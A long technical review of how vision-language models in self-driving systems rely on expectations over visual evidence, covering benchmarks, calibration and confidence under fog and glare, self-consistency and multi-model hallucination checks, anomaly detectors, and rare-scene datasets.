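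Many driving benchmarks score written answers with BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. "The black car ahead is turning left" and "The black car ahead is turning right" share six of their seven words, but a planner must treat them differently. On DriveBench's prediction questions, the DriveLM model scored far higher than the others on ROUGE, but GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B scored higher than DriveLM when GPT-3.5 graded the answers. Fine-tuning seems to have taught DriveLM mainly how the reference answers are phrased.

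A model used as a grader can judge meaning as well as wording, but it also tends to reward answers that would suit any road. In one example from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o was shown a blurred scene and asked which actions could cause a collision with the object ahead. Its answer, sudden acceleration and a lane change, scored 87 out of 100. In two other examples, with different scenes and corruptions, the grader gave the same four models identical scores of 60, 60, 58 and 40. The grader also needs context. It gave one answer 86 when it had only the reference answer, 65 when the question was added, and 60 when a description of the objects was added as well.

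Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, found similar problems in a competition they entered that used questions of this kind. Longer answers scored higher, and the scoring system marked "A" alone as wrong but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option. Their entry also shows that a high score under corruption can come from information other than the image. They raised perception accuracy from 68% to 97%, partly by supplying, as text, dataset annotations that a car on the road would not have, including the type, distance and movement of each object.

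### Newer models without the evidence

Later research suggests that stronger models can still answer without an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro on six general and medical benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. None of the benchmarks concerned driving, and the medical ones were the easiest to answer without images.

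Telling the model that the image is missing also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they compared than when they removed the image silently. Tests that announce the removal would therefore show less reliance on expectation than tests that don't. Silent removal is closer to a fault in a car, where a camera frame may fail to arrive.

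They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, leaving about a quarter of each benchmark. On the 240 remaining questions about microscope pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of the fall comes from the filter, which kept only questions that all three models had guessed wrong. But this also makes the remaining questions a little like the closed lanes, since the answer that seems likely in advance is usually wrong. Asadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks often can't show whether models use images, not that models never use them.

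A car's cameras may show the relevant object but miss something else the question requires, which happens more often than losing every image at once. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this situation with 20,151 questions. Each question has one set of views that supports an answer and another that lacks necessary evidence. For example, the second set may still show a vehicle but leave out the frames that revealed its motion. The model should answer when given the first set and abstain when given the second.

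Five open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, answered in 30 to 71% of the cases where they should have abstained. Qwen3-VL-8B got 83% of the motion questions right when it had the frames that showed motion. But it almost never abstained when those frames were missing, so it handled both versions correctly for only 1% of the questions.

Training can change this, at least on similar questions. After Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on such pairs, unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0.4% in one and from 51% to 1.7% in the other. Accuracy with sufficient evidence also rose, so the models hadn't simply learned to always abstain. However, the training and test questions came from the same dataset and procedure. The models may have learned which kinds of view require abstention in this benchmark, which might not help when a different kind of evidence is missing.

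### Yes-or-no questions about the road

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, used all four controls on driving scenes. They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. With the images, accuracy was 60 to 78% on questions about bad weather and 64 to 80% on questions about junctions.

When given a blank image instead of a road scene, the models often still recommended an action with confidence, though they sometimes refused. Gangisetty and colleagues describe performance without images as strong, but the main paper's results tables cover only the tests with images. DriveBench is therefore the better source for how much accuracy depends on the image.

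The most useful result is that models with the same overall accuracy can differ in their bias towards yes or no. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes (68%) or no (66%), but SmolVLM leaned heavily towards "no", so it scored 44% when the answer was yes and 86% when it was no. A third model, Moondream, leaned towards "yes". It scored 80% on night scenes, where a driver does need headlights and more caution, and only 37% on clear days. All six models did better at night than on clear days, although it is easier to see on a clear day. Much of their apparent skill at night may therefore be a general tendency to recommend caution.

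At junctions, the models answered 78 to 87% of perception questions correctly, but only 34 to 81% of questions about hazards. This fits the distinction between missing an object and drawing a wrong inference from an object identified correctly. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked the models to explain cases they had got wrong, the models often gave general safety advice or cited wet roads and blocked views that weren't in the image.

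For the paired-image control, Gangisetty and colleagues took 24 clear scenes and generated versions with fog, rain and snow. The models changed their answers in 29% of comparisons on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Gangisetty and colleagues take a low rate as a sign that a model makes little use of the image. That is plausible for Moondream, but the measure counts every change, right or wrong. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether there is a traffic light. Judging whether 39% is better than 29% would require knowing how many answers should have changed.

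Negation is easier to score because the right answer always reverses. A model that ignored the word "not" would get the negated question wrong whenever it got the original right. Moondream scored 60% on the original weather questions, so it would score about 40% on the negated ones if it ignored "not", and it scored 37%. Only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than chance on the negated weather questions, at 73%, but it scored only 57% on negated questions about the positions of road users at junctions. Rewording that kept the meaning affected the models much less, and their answers to the weather questions stayed the same 79 to 87% of the time. The fault may therefore lie in how the models process "not", and a model could fail this test even if it uses the image well.

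These models are much smaller than the leading ones, but they are still relevant because NVIDIA's onboard model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is no larger than the smallest of them. However, NVIDIA trained it for driving, so its results could be quite different.

### Pictures that contradict common sense

Unlike these tests, *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes the usual answer wrong, using 300 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair is ordinary and the other contains a visible oddity, such as a hand with six fingers, a blue banana or mice hunting a cat. People checked that the oddity was clear. Each multiple-choice question offers the answer for the odd picture, the common-sense answer and two others.

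| Model | Correct, ordinary picture | Correct, odd picture | Share of errors on odd pictures that matched common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 96% | 74% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 65% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 59% | 73% |

Across all eight leading models tested, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the odd pictures. The last column is the best evidence for the cause. In every model, well over half of the errors matched common sense, compared with the third or so expected if the models had failed to see the oddity and picked a wrong option at random. The Bayesian account, in which expectation outweighs evidence, predicts this pattern.

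The average drop was smaller on yes-or-no questions, at 16 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on the odd pictures (90%) than on the ordinary ones (88%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious model may simply answer "no" more often. That bias would raise its score on the odd pictures, because "no" tends to be the right answer to these questions about them.

Accuracy improved with model size and with reasoning before the answer, but the problem remained. Among versions of Qwen3-VL that answer directly, accuracy on odd pictures rose from 36% with 2 billion parameters to 51% with 32 billion, averaged over both question formats. The 32-billion version that reasons first reached 58%. But reasoning can also repeat the usual answer instead of describing the picture. When a 2-billion-parameter version had to count the fingers on a six-fingered hand, it listed them from thumb to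 little finger and counted five.

It is unclear whether driving would be easier or harder than these tests. Six-fingered hands are much rarer than closed lanes, so the expectation against them should be stronger, which would make the tests harder. But many of the test questions include a hint, such as the word "unusual" or a mention of the odd possibility, and a driving model gets no such hint about the next lane.

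*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), which uses the same pictures, warns that indiscriminately making models rely less on their expectations can correct errors on odd images but cause new ones on ordinary images. The net effect depends on how rare odd scenes are. If one scene in 10,000 is odd and a method corrects the model's answer on a quarter of those, it fixes one error per 40,000 scenes. One new error per 40,000 ordinary scenes would cancel that gain, unless the fixed errors were more dangerous than the new ones.

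### Real bad weather

DriveBench's fog and snow are digital effects. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 frames recorded on real roads, many in fog, rain, sleet or snow. The models received the camera image along with lidar and radar readings drawn as overhead pictures. The first column of scores below covers questions about how well each sensor can detect an object and whether the sensors agree.

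| Model | Judging what the sensors show | Identifying the risk | Choosing a cautious action | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9% | 53.3% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 68.3% | 99.8% | 72.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3% | 56.8% | 99.6% | 42.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models know they should be cautious but don't fully understand what is dangerous. Even saying that the models know to be cautious may give them too much credit. The questions about cautious actions ask what to do when visibility is poor or an object's state is uncertain, so the careful option is presumably almost always right. A model that always chose it would do very well without using any information about the weather, just as a model that always answers "going straight" does well on DriveLM.

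The scores also need careful interpretation because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped refine the questions and their labels, which may have favoured it, although people checked the results. Alpamayo 1.5 was built to plan paths, and overhead pictures of lidar and radar are not its normal input. Yan and colleagues report that most models judge the sensors best in normal weather, but the two leading models scored higher in some bad weather on questions about how visible an object is to a given sensor. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet, while Gemini scored 56% in normal weather and 57% in fog.

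Bad weather is also a poor substitute for a rare scene. Fog makes a road harder to see but doesn't make it unfamiliar, and driving data contain plenty of fog. A model could pass every test of this kind and still misread a police officer's signal in clear weather.

### From answers to driving

A wrong answer affects driving most directly when the language model passes hints to a planner. When the model outputs the path itself, the link between its answers and its driving is much less certain.

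*CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares question answering with path planning in ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose VLMs, using 7,285 questions about cause and effect and 1,000 paths for altered scenes. It found no statistical correlation between how accurately the models answered and how close their paths were to the correct ones. When a prompt described a change to the scene, the models rarely adjusted their paths appropriately. With only thirteen models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but its result does not support treating good answers as evidence of good driving, or assuming that a model that fails DriveBench must drive badly.

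A more direct test changes the image and measures the planned path, without asking the model a question. *SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, describes a set of edited camera images suited to this. In 400 pairs the edit removes the vehicle in front, and in another 400 it adds a pedestrian to an open road. Two further sets of 400 change the scene to night or heavy rain and leave every object in place. Two people checked that nothing else had changed in each pair. A planner that uses the image should respond strongly to the pedestrian and at most slow down a little for the rain. All four edits involve things that are common in any driving dataset. To test the situations for which developers added language models, the same method would need images of things like burning vehicles and misleading cones.

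## Whether a model can tell that it is wrong

A model that mistakes a closed lane for an open one does less harm if its confidence also drops, because the planner can then slow down. This works only if confidence falls in the scenes where the model is wrong, including scenes too rare to affect an average. Otherwise, the car needs another way to detect the error while driving.

### Two measures of confidence

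Researchers get a model's confidence either by asking for it in words or by reading the probability that the model gives its answer. To check calibration, they sort answers into groups ("bins") by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

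Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = *P*(*c*<sub>right</sub> > *c*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ *P*(*c*<sub>right</sub> = *c*<sub>wrong</sub>)

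An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never changes. If it is 99% confident when right and 98% when wrong, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE will be large if it is often wrong.

Calibration error and AUROC are not much use for rare scenes when computed over ordinary driving. Suppose that 0.1% of scenes are rare, and that the model is 95% confident but only 40% right on them. The rare scenes add 0.001 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.00055 to the average calibration error, which is too little to notice. Even that can disappear if the ordinary answers in the same bin are also 95% confident but right about 95.06% of the time, because the two gaps cancel. AUROC barely changes either, because if the model is wrong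 on 5% of ordinary scenes, the rare ones supply only about 1% of its errors.

Recalibrating the model doesn't make its confidence reliable in rare scenes. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to convert the model's confidence into a more accurate figure. But the curve converts every 95% into the same new number, whether the scene is ordinary or rare. Fitting a separate curve for rare scenes would take more examples of them than developers have.

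It is also unclear how to define a VLA's confidence. Zollo and Zemel, who tested robot arms in simulation, average the probabilities of the model's chosen action tokens. A path generator like Alpamayo's action expert doesn't choose tokens, and Zollo and Zemel leave such models to future work.

### Confidence under glare, fog and blur

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured models' accuracy and confidence together in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested three general-purpose models and two built for driving, DriveFusionQA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, on four sets of driving questions. They gave each model clean images and versions with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens.

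Glare did the most damage to the general-purpose models on 1,117 questions about objects, their number and their state. Each cell gives the result with clean images, then with glare.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% / 30% | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% / 30% | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% / 37% | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
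| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% / 36% | 0.62 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.22 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50% / 45% | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.22 |

With glare, Qwen's accuracy fell by nearly 13 percentage points and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 14. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare. The model got many more questions wrong but, on this assumption, became no less confident. The same calculation gives Gemma an average confidence of 93% in both conditions.

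With glare, DriveFusionQA's accuracy and ECE both improved slightly, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.55, which means that its uncertainty became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. A developer who checked only accuracy and ECE would miss this problem. On clean images, Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, so its uncertainty was almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

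Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, not the signal used for ECE. This score also accounts for how much the answer depends on the important parts of the image, which should favour the models, if anything. But on questions from French driving theory tests, AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 for every model and condition, while accuracy changed by little more than two percentage points.

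Another method strengthens the parts of the image that a model attends to. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the French questions by about seven percentage points, with or without corruption, but all three measures of the model's confidence got worse. The method usually added less than a second, though in one case it added three.

### How confidence changes as visibility falls

Labels such as "severe fog" don't tell an engineer at what point a model stops being reliable. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used a scale in metres. Visibility *V* is the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2%. The share of an object's light that gets through the fog from distance *z* is

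*t* = e<sup>−3.912 *z* / *V*</sup>

which is 2% when *z* equals *V*. They estimated the depth of each part of 1,000 everyday photographs and used the formula to add fog, from a visibility of 250 metres down to about 2. Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to identify an object in a red box from four options. In a separate run, the models could also choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in another, "I don't know".

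These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Confidence from probabilities | Confidence in words | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 2.0 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

At a visibility of 2 metres, the model did no better than guessing but was still 81 to 90% confident. All five models had lost half of their advantage over guessing when visibility fell to 12 to 16 metres. In four of them, the confidence computed from probabilities had not fallen halfway to the guessing level even at 2 metres, at most a sixth of the visibility at which their accuracy had done so. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident throughout, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Telling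 two of the models to give a low confidence number if the image was unclear didn't help.

In lighter fog, where Qwen3-VL-2B was mostly right, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres. At 2 metres, where the model was mostly wrong, the AUROC was 0.53, which is close to chance.

Giving the models an option to abstain worked much better, at least when the option named the problem. This fits DriveBench's finding that models mention corruption mainly when asked. But how well this worked also depended on the form of the question. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the boxed object was, say, a car, the models answered "no" almost every time in the densest fog. The four confident models were 92 to 100% sure of that answer and chose "too unclear" in at most 1% of cases. A planner that asks "Is there a pedestrian ahead?"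 could get a confident "no" for the same reason.

The distances in metres call for caution because they rely on estimated depths and on photographs that weren't taken for driving. The typical scene was about 14 metres deep, so the models failed roughly when visibility fell to that depth. By the formula, an object four times as far away would fade just as much at four times the visibility. The stated confidence of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell to 61% in the densest fog, so larger models may do better.

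Fauzan and Surya suggest a separate visibility estimator that makes the system abstain before it queries the model, though they didn't test one. This is sensible for fog, which can be measured without understanding the scene, but it wouldn't help when the model draws a wrong inference from a clear image.

### Asking the same model again

If a model's confidence is unreliable, developers can check whether its answers are consistent. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced this idea for text, on the theory that a model will repeat what it knows but vary what it makes up. Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, adapted it to driving images from the United States and Sweden. The check works like this:

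1. The VLM describes the same images several times, with some randomness, so that the captions can differ.
2. The system splits the first caption into sentences.
3. A language model answers yes or no to whether each of the other captions supports each sentence.
4. The share of yes answers is the sentence's consistency score, and the system removes sentences with low scores.

Dona and colleagues found that this check can filter out hallucinations, but that it worked better by day than at dawn, dusk or night, when a car would benefit from it most. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) still uses a version of the check, with five lists of objects for each image, to supplement testing before deployment.

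How many errors the check catches depends on how often the model repeats them. Suppose that there are five captions, and that the system removes a statement from the first unless at least two of the other four support it. If each of the others has a probability *p* of containing the same statement, the chance of removal is

(1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup> + 4*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>

The check measures how often captions mention an object, not whether the object is there. It removes an invented pedestrian 82% of the time if the pedestrian appears in one caption in five, but only 0.4% of the time if it appears in nine out of ten. By the same formula, it wrongly removes a real pedestrian in the distance 31% of the time if half of the captions mention them.

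At the closed lane with cones, the check makes things worse. When a model has a 99% probability of writing "open", the chance that the check removes this false statement is about four in a million. If the first caption correctly says "closed", the check removes that true statement 99.9% of the time.

Real models repeat some hallucinations. In *BetterCheck* (2025), Dona and colleagues had three VLMs describe each of 500 images from Waymo's public dataset three times. At least one sentence was false in 3% of GPT-4o's captions, 12% of MiniCPM-V's and 28% of LLaVA's. LLaVA described parking meters and fire hydrants on many streets that had none. Both are expected on an American street, so LLaVA may well repeat them in further captions.

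GPT-4o left out about 22% of the labelled traffic objects. Omissions are even harder to detect, because an object that the model never mentions leaves no sentence to check. *BetterCheck* also compares the other captions' sentences with the first caption, which can reveal an omission if at least one of them mentions the object. Dona, in *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks*, found that a vote among three answers did little for models that often miss pedestrians. Adding information from earlier moments in the video did help, probably because the pedestrian was easier to see in some of those moments.

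Repeated sampling is also slow. *SelfCheckGPT* describes its best version as "quite computationally heavy". Alpamayo-R1 takes about 70 milliseconds to write its reasoning text, so writing four more texts one after another would add about 280 milliseconds, and checking them would take more time. Writing them in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware in the car.

### Comparing several models

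Different models might make different mistakes, in which case comparing them should reveal more. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, had three small VLMs describe the same scene. Another network turns each caption into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and the system stacks these as the rows of a matrix *M*. It then splits the matrix in two:

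*M* = *R* + *E*

*R* is a simplified ("low-rank") version of *M*, built from the fewest shared patterns that account for 95% of the variation, and *E* is the remainder. If a caption's row in *E* is large, the caption has content that the shared patterns don't explain, so the system selects the caption with the smallest row.

Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 scenes, shrinking the images and increasing the randomness to produce more errors. The selected caption was free of hallucinations 87% of the time, compared with 71 to 80% for single captions from the three models and 79 to 82% when the models debated and revised their captions. Applying the method to ten captions from one model gave only 73 to 81%, so most of the benefit came from using different models.

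The method ranks captions and always selects one, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate and doesn't warn the planner that all of the captions may be wrong. In 13% of scenes, it gave the planner a caption that contained a hallucination. It took 0.84 seconds per scene, about half as long as the fastest debate.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an object that every model hallucinates. If three models are each wrong in 20% of scenes and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.8% of scenes. If they are all wrong in the same scenes, this happens in 20% of scenes, and the models may agree perfectly each time. Rare scenes are likely to be closer to the second case, since the models learned similar expectations from similar text and pictures. Most errors by leading models on *CDH-Bench* also followed common sense.

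Ranking captions by agreement may also discard a correct one. If two models describe an ordinary street and the third reports that the officer is signalling the car to stop, the third caption agrees least with the others. The ranking doesn't show whether that caption includes an invented detail or a crucial fact that the other two omitted.

A model's internal state might reveal a conflict that its captions don't. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the features just before the output as evidence for or against each possible output. They need only a single run of the model to calculate how much the evidence conflicts and how much is missing. Hallucinations were associated with high conflict, and failures on out-of-distribution input with missing evidence. This is consistent with the internal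 conflict that *FADE* found. The method would be fast enough for a car, but it needs testing on driving scenes.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A third approach ignores what the model says about the scene and asks whether the scene resembles anything the system has handled before. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a system for drones and also tested its detector on simulated driving. Before deployment, it stores an embedding *e*<sub>i</sub> of each ordinary scene. While the vehicle moves, it computes an embedding *e*<sub>t</sub> of the current scene and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest version of the score uses only the closest match:

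*s* = −max<sub>i</sub> (*e*<sub>i</sub> · *e*<sub>t</sub>) / (‖*e*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*e*<sub>t</sub>‖)

The system compares two scenes using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It also scores each ordinary scene against the others and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of these scores fall below it. When a new scene scores above the threshold, a slower language model starts to reason about whether the scene is dangerous. Meanwhile, the vehicle follows a path from which it can still reach each of its fallback plans.

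The simulated driving scenes included a stop sign printed on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights. When Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, embedded lists of the objects in each scene, the detector caught 95% of unusual scenes and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones. The lists were perfect, though, because they came from the simulator. With embeddings of the camera image instead, the detector caught 86%, also with 5% false alarms. GPT-4V, reasoning in text about the image, caught 89% with 10% false alarms.

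The image version depended heavily on having stored scenes from the same route. When Sinha and colleagues stored only scenes from routes that never passed an unusual object, false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because the detector flagged streets that merely looked new. A carmaker can't record every street its customers might drive on, the way a robotaxi company can record its service area.

The rates below don't measure quite the same thing, because the first two methods test for false statements and the last tests for unusual scenes. The rates for repeated captions come from the formula above.

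| Method | What it catches | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five captions from one model | 82% of inventions that recur in one caption in five, 0.4% of those that recur in nine in ten | 31% for a true detail that half of the captions mention | About 0.28 s for the extra texts, plus checking |
| Low-rank comparison of three models | Raises no alarm (the chosen caption is clean in 87% of scenes) | None | 0.84 s |
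| Embedding comparison, Mistral | 95% of unusual scenes, given perfect object lists | 5% of ordinary scenes | About 0.35 s |

Unlike the other two methods, embedding comparison can raise an alarm even when every model agrees on the wrong answer. But it only works if the scene looks unusual. Cones are common on roads, so a closed lane with a few of them may closely match a stored scene in which the lane was open.

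When unusual scenes are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If 100 scenes in 100,000 are unusual, the detector catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, or about 53 for every real one. The slower language model then has to decide which alarms call for a fallback. In a text-based test about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the car would carry out about 585 fallbacks, of which about 85 would be needed.

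### What abstaining costs a moving car

A model answering questions can say "I don't know" and stop there. A car has to do something in the meantime, and at 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres every second. It covers about 5 metres while the Mistral detector runs and 12 during the low-rank comparison. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, a reasoned answer took 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 from GPT-4, both over a network, which comes to 43 and 262 metres. Current models are faster, but a car that drives on at full speed still needs to notice the hazard from farther away than

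*v* × *K* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *K* the delay and *a* its braking. With a delay of 3.1 seconds and moderate braking of 3 m/s², that is about 75 metres, of which braking accounts for only 32.

The car could brake while waiting. After 3.1 seconds of moderate braking, it would have travelled 29 metres and slowed to about 17 km/h. This does little harm if the alarm is real, but most alarms are false, and on a busy road braking for each one could surprise the driver behind. By the rule for the closed lane, slowing is worthwhile only if missing a real hazard is more than about 53 times as bad as slowing unnecessarily.

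In 500 simulated drone flights, the system from Sinha and colleagues, which plans for the language model's delay in answering, always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the danger was confirmed did so in 15%. Sinha and colleagues also prove that their vehicle will reach the chosen fallback if the language model answers in time and the vehicle moves as predicted. However, a car in a tunnel or in the middle lane may have no fallback comparable to a drone landing in a field.

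The proof doesn't cover whether the language model's choice is correct. If the detector flags a closed lane but the language model infers that cones usually mean a crew has finished work, the car will speed up again, perhaps on a path that passes every rule-based check.

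## Performance on collections of rare road scenes

Two mistakes by Tesla cars prompted some of the first research on language models and rare road scenes. One car met a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. Others braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars had arguably detected these objects correctly but drawn the wrong inference from them. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could spot such "semantic anomalies", or unusual combinations of familiar things.

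### Traffic lights on a lorry

They built 69 scenes in a driving simulator. Twenty had ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The others had a stop sign on a billboard, a lorry carrying a traffic light, or something strange in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The simulated car obeyed every sign and light it detected, so the misleading ones made it stop in places like the middle of a junction. (Sinha and colleagues later used the same scenes to test their detector.)

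Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then answered questions about each object, such as whether it was common and whether it could make the car behave unsafely. Elhafsi and colleagues repeated the test with perfect lists from the simulator.

| | Object detector's lists | Perfect lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards caught | 94% | 100% |
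| Lorries carrying traffic lights caught | 84% | 100% |
| Strange objects caught | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms, ordinary stop signs | 9% | 3% |
| False alarms, ordinary traffic lights | 46% | 15% |
| False alarms, all scenes | 22% | 8% |

Overall, the model caught 92% of the anomalies with the detector's lists. But Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the model raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, whereas they counted false alarms separately for each half-second observation. If an anomaly stays in view for three seconds, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would catch it 77% of the time. The result with perfect lists is much stronger evidence, because the model caught all 50 anomalies, while random alarms on 8% of observations would catch only 39% of them.

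Two standard detectors, which look for uncertain or unusual-looking input, caught only 30% and 48% of the anomalies. The language model could recognise misleading scenes, but it flagged only 9% of the object detector's errors, while one of the standard detectors flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate.

Its judgement could also depend on the order of the objects in the list. In one case, it accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a self-driving car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs", then reversed that verdict when the order changed. GPT-4o, which received the images directly, made similar mistakes in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025). It treated a billboard stop sign as a useful safety reminder, and it flagged one lorry for being misaligned without objecting to the traffic light on the back. Both models are old now, but the scenes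 were easier than most because the researchers had copied them from known failures.

### Grading descriptions of rare scenes

Larger collections use real footage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CODA-LM, a benchmark built from 9,768 road scenes containing unusual objects or unusual examples of common ones. A model has to describe everything in the image that matters for driving, explain one marked object, and suggest what the driver should do.

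GPT-4V drafted the reference answers, and human annotators checked and corrected them. GPT-4 then graded each model's answers against the references from 1 to 10, without seeing the images. When it ranked pairs of answers, its rankings matched human ones 84 to 90% of the time. A model loses points for mentioning an object that isn't in the reference. This discourages models from inventing objects, but it also penalises them for mentioning real objects that GPT-4V and the annotators missed.

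In 2024, GPT-4V scored 5.8 for describing the scene, 5.6 for explaining the marked object and 6.3 for its suggestions, probably helped by having drafted the reference answers. A model that Chen, Li and colleagues trained on other CODA-LM scenes scored 7.8 on marked objects. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reported 5.2, 7.3 and 5.6 on the same three tasks for its own model, UniVLT. UniVLT's score for describing the scene was the best among the open models compared in the paper, but lower than GPT-4V's 2024 score.

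Still images don't show how a hazard develops. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips covering 88 kinds of event. About half the clips ended in a collision. GPT-5, which did best, classified 98% of the clips as unusual or dangerous but identified what was wrong in only 47%. Every clip contained a hazard, so a model that always answered "dangerous" would have scored 100% on the classification. When asked only to describe each clip, GPT-5 correctly mentioned the hazard in 31%.

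Manalu and colleagues report two common failures. Some fluent descriptions left out the hazard, and others included vehicles or actions that weren't there. Showing the models only the part of the clip with the hazard didn't help much. Neither models trained for driving nor models that reason before answering had a consistent advantage.

### Grading paths in the Waymo dataset

The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E) tests the path a model plans instead of its description of a scene. To choose the dataset's 4,021 segments, Waymo used rules to search its driving logs for scenes in set categories, such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the road (Xu, Lin et al., 2025). It also used Gemini to search for unusual objects.

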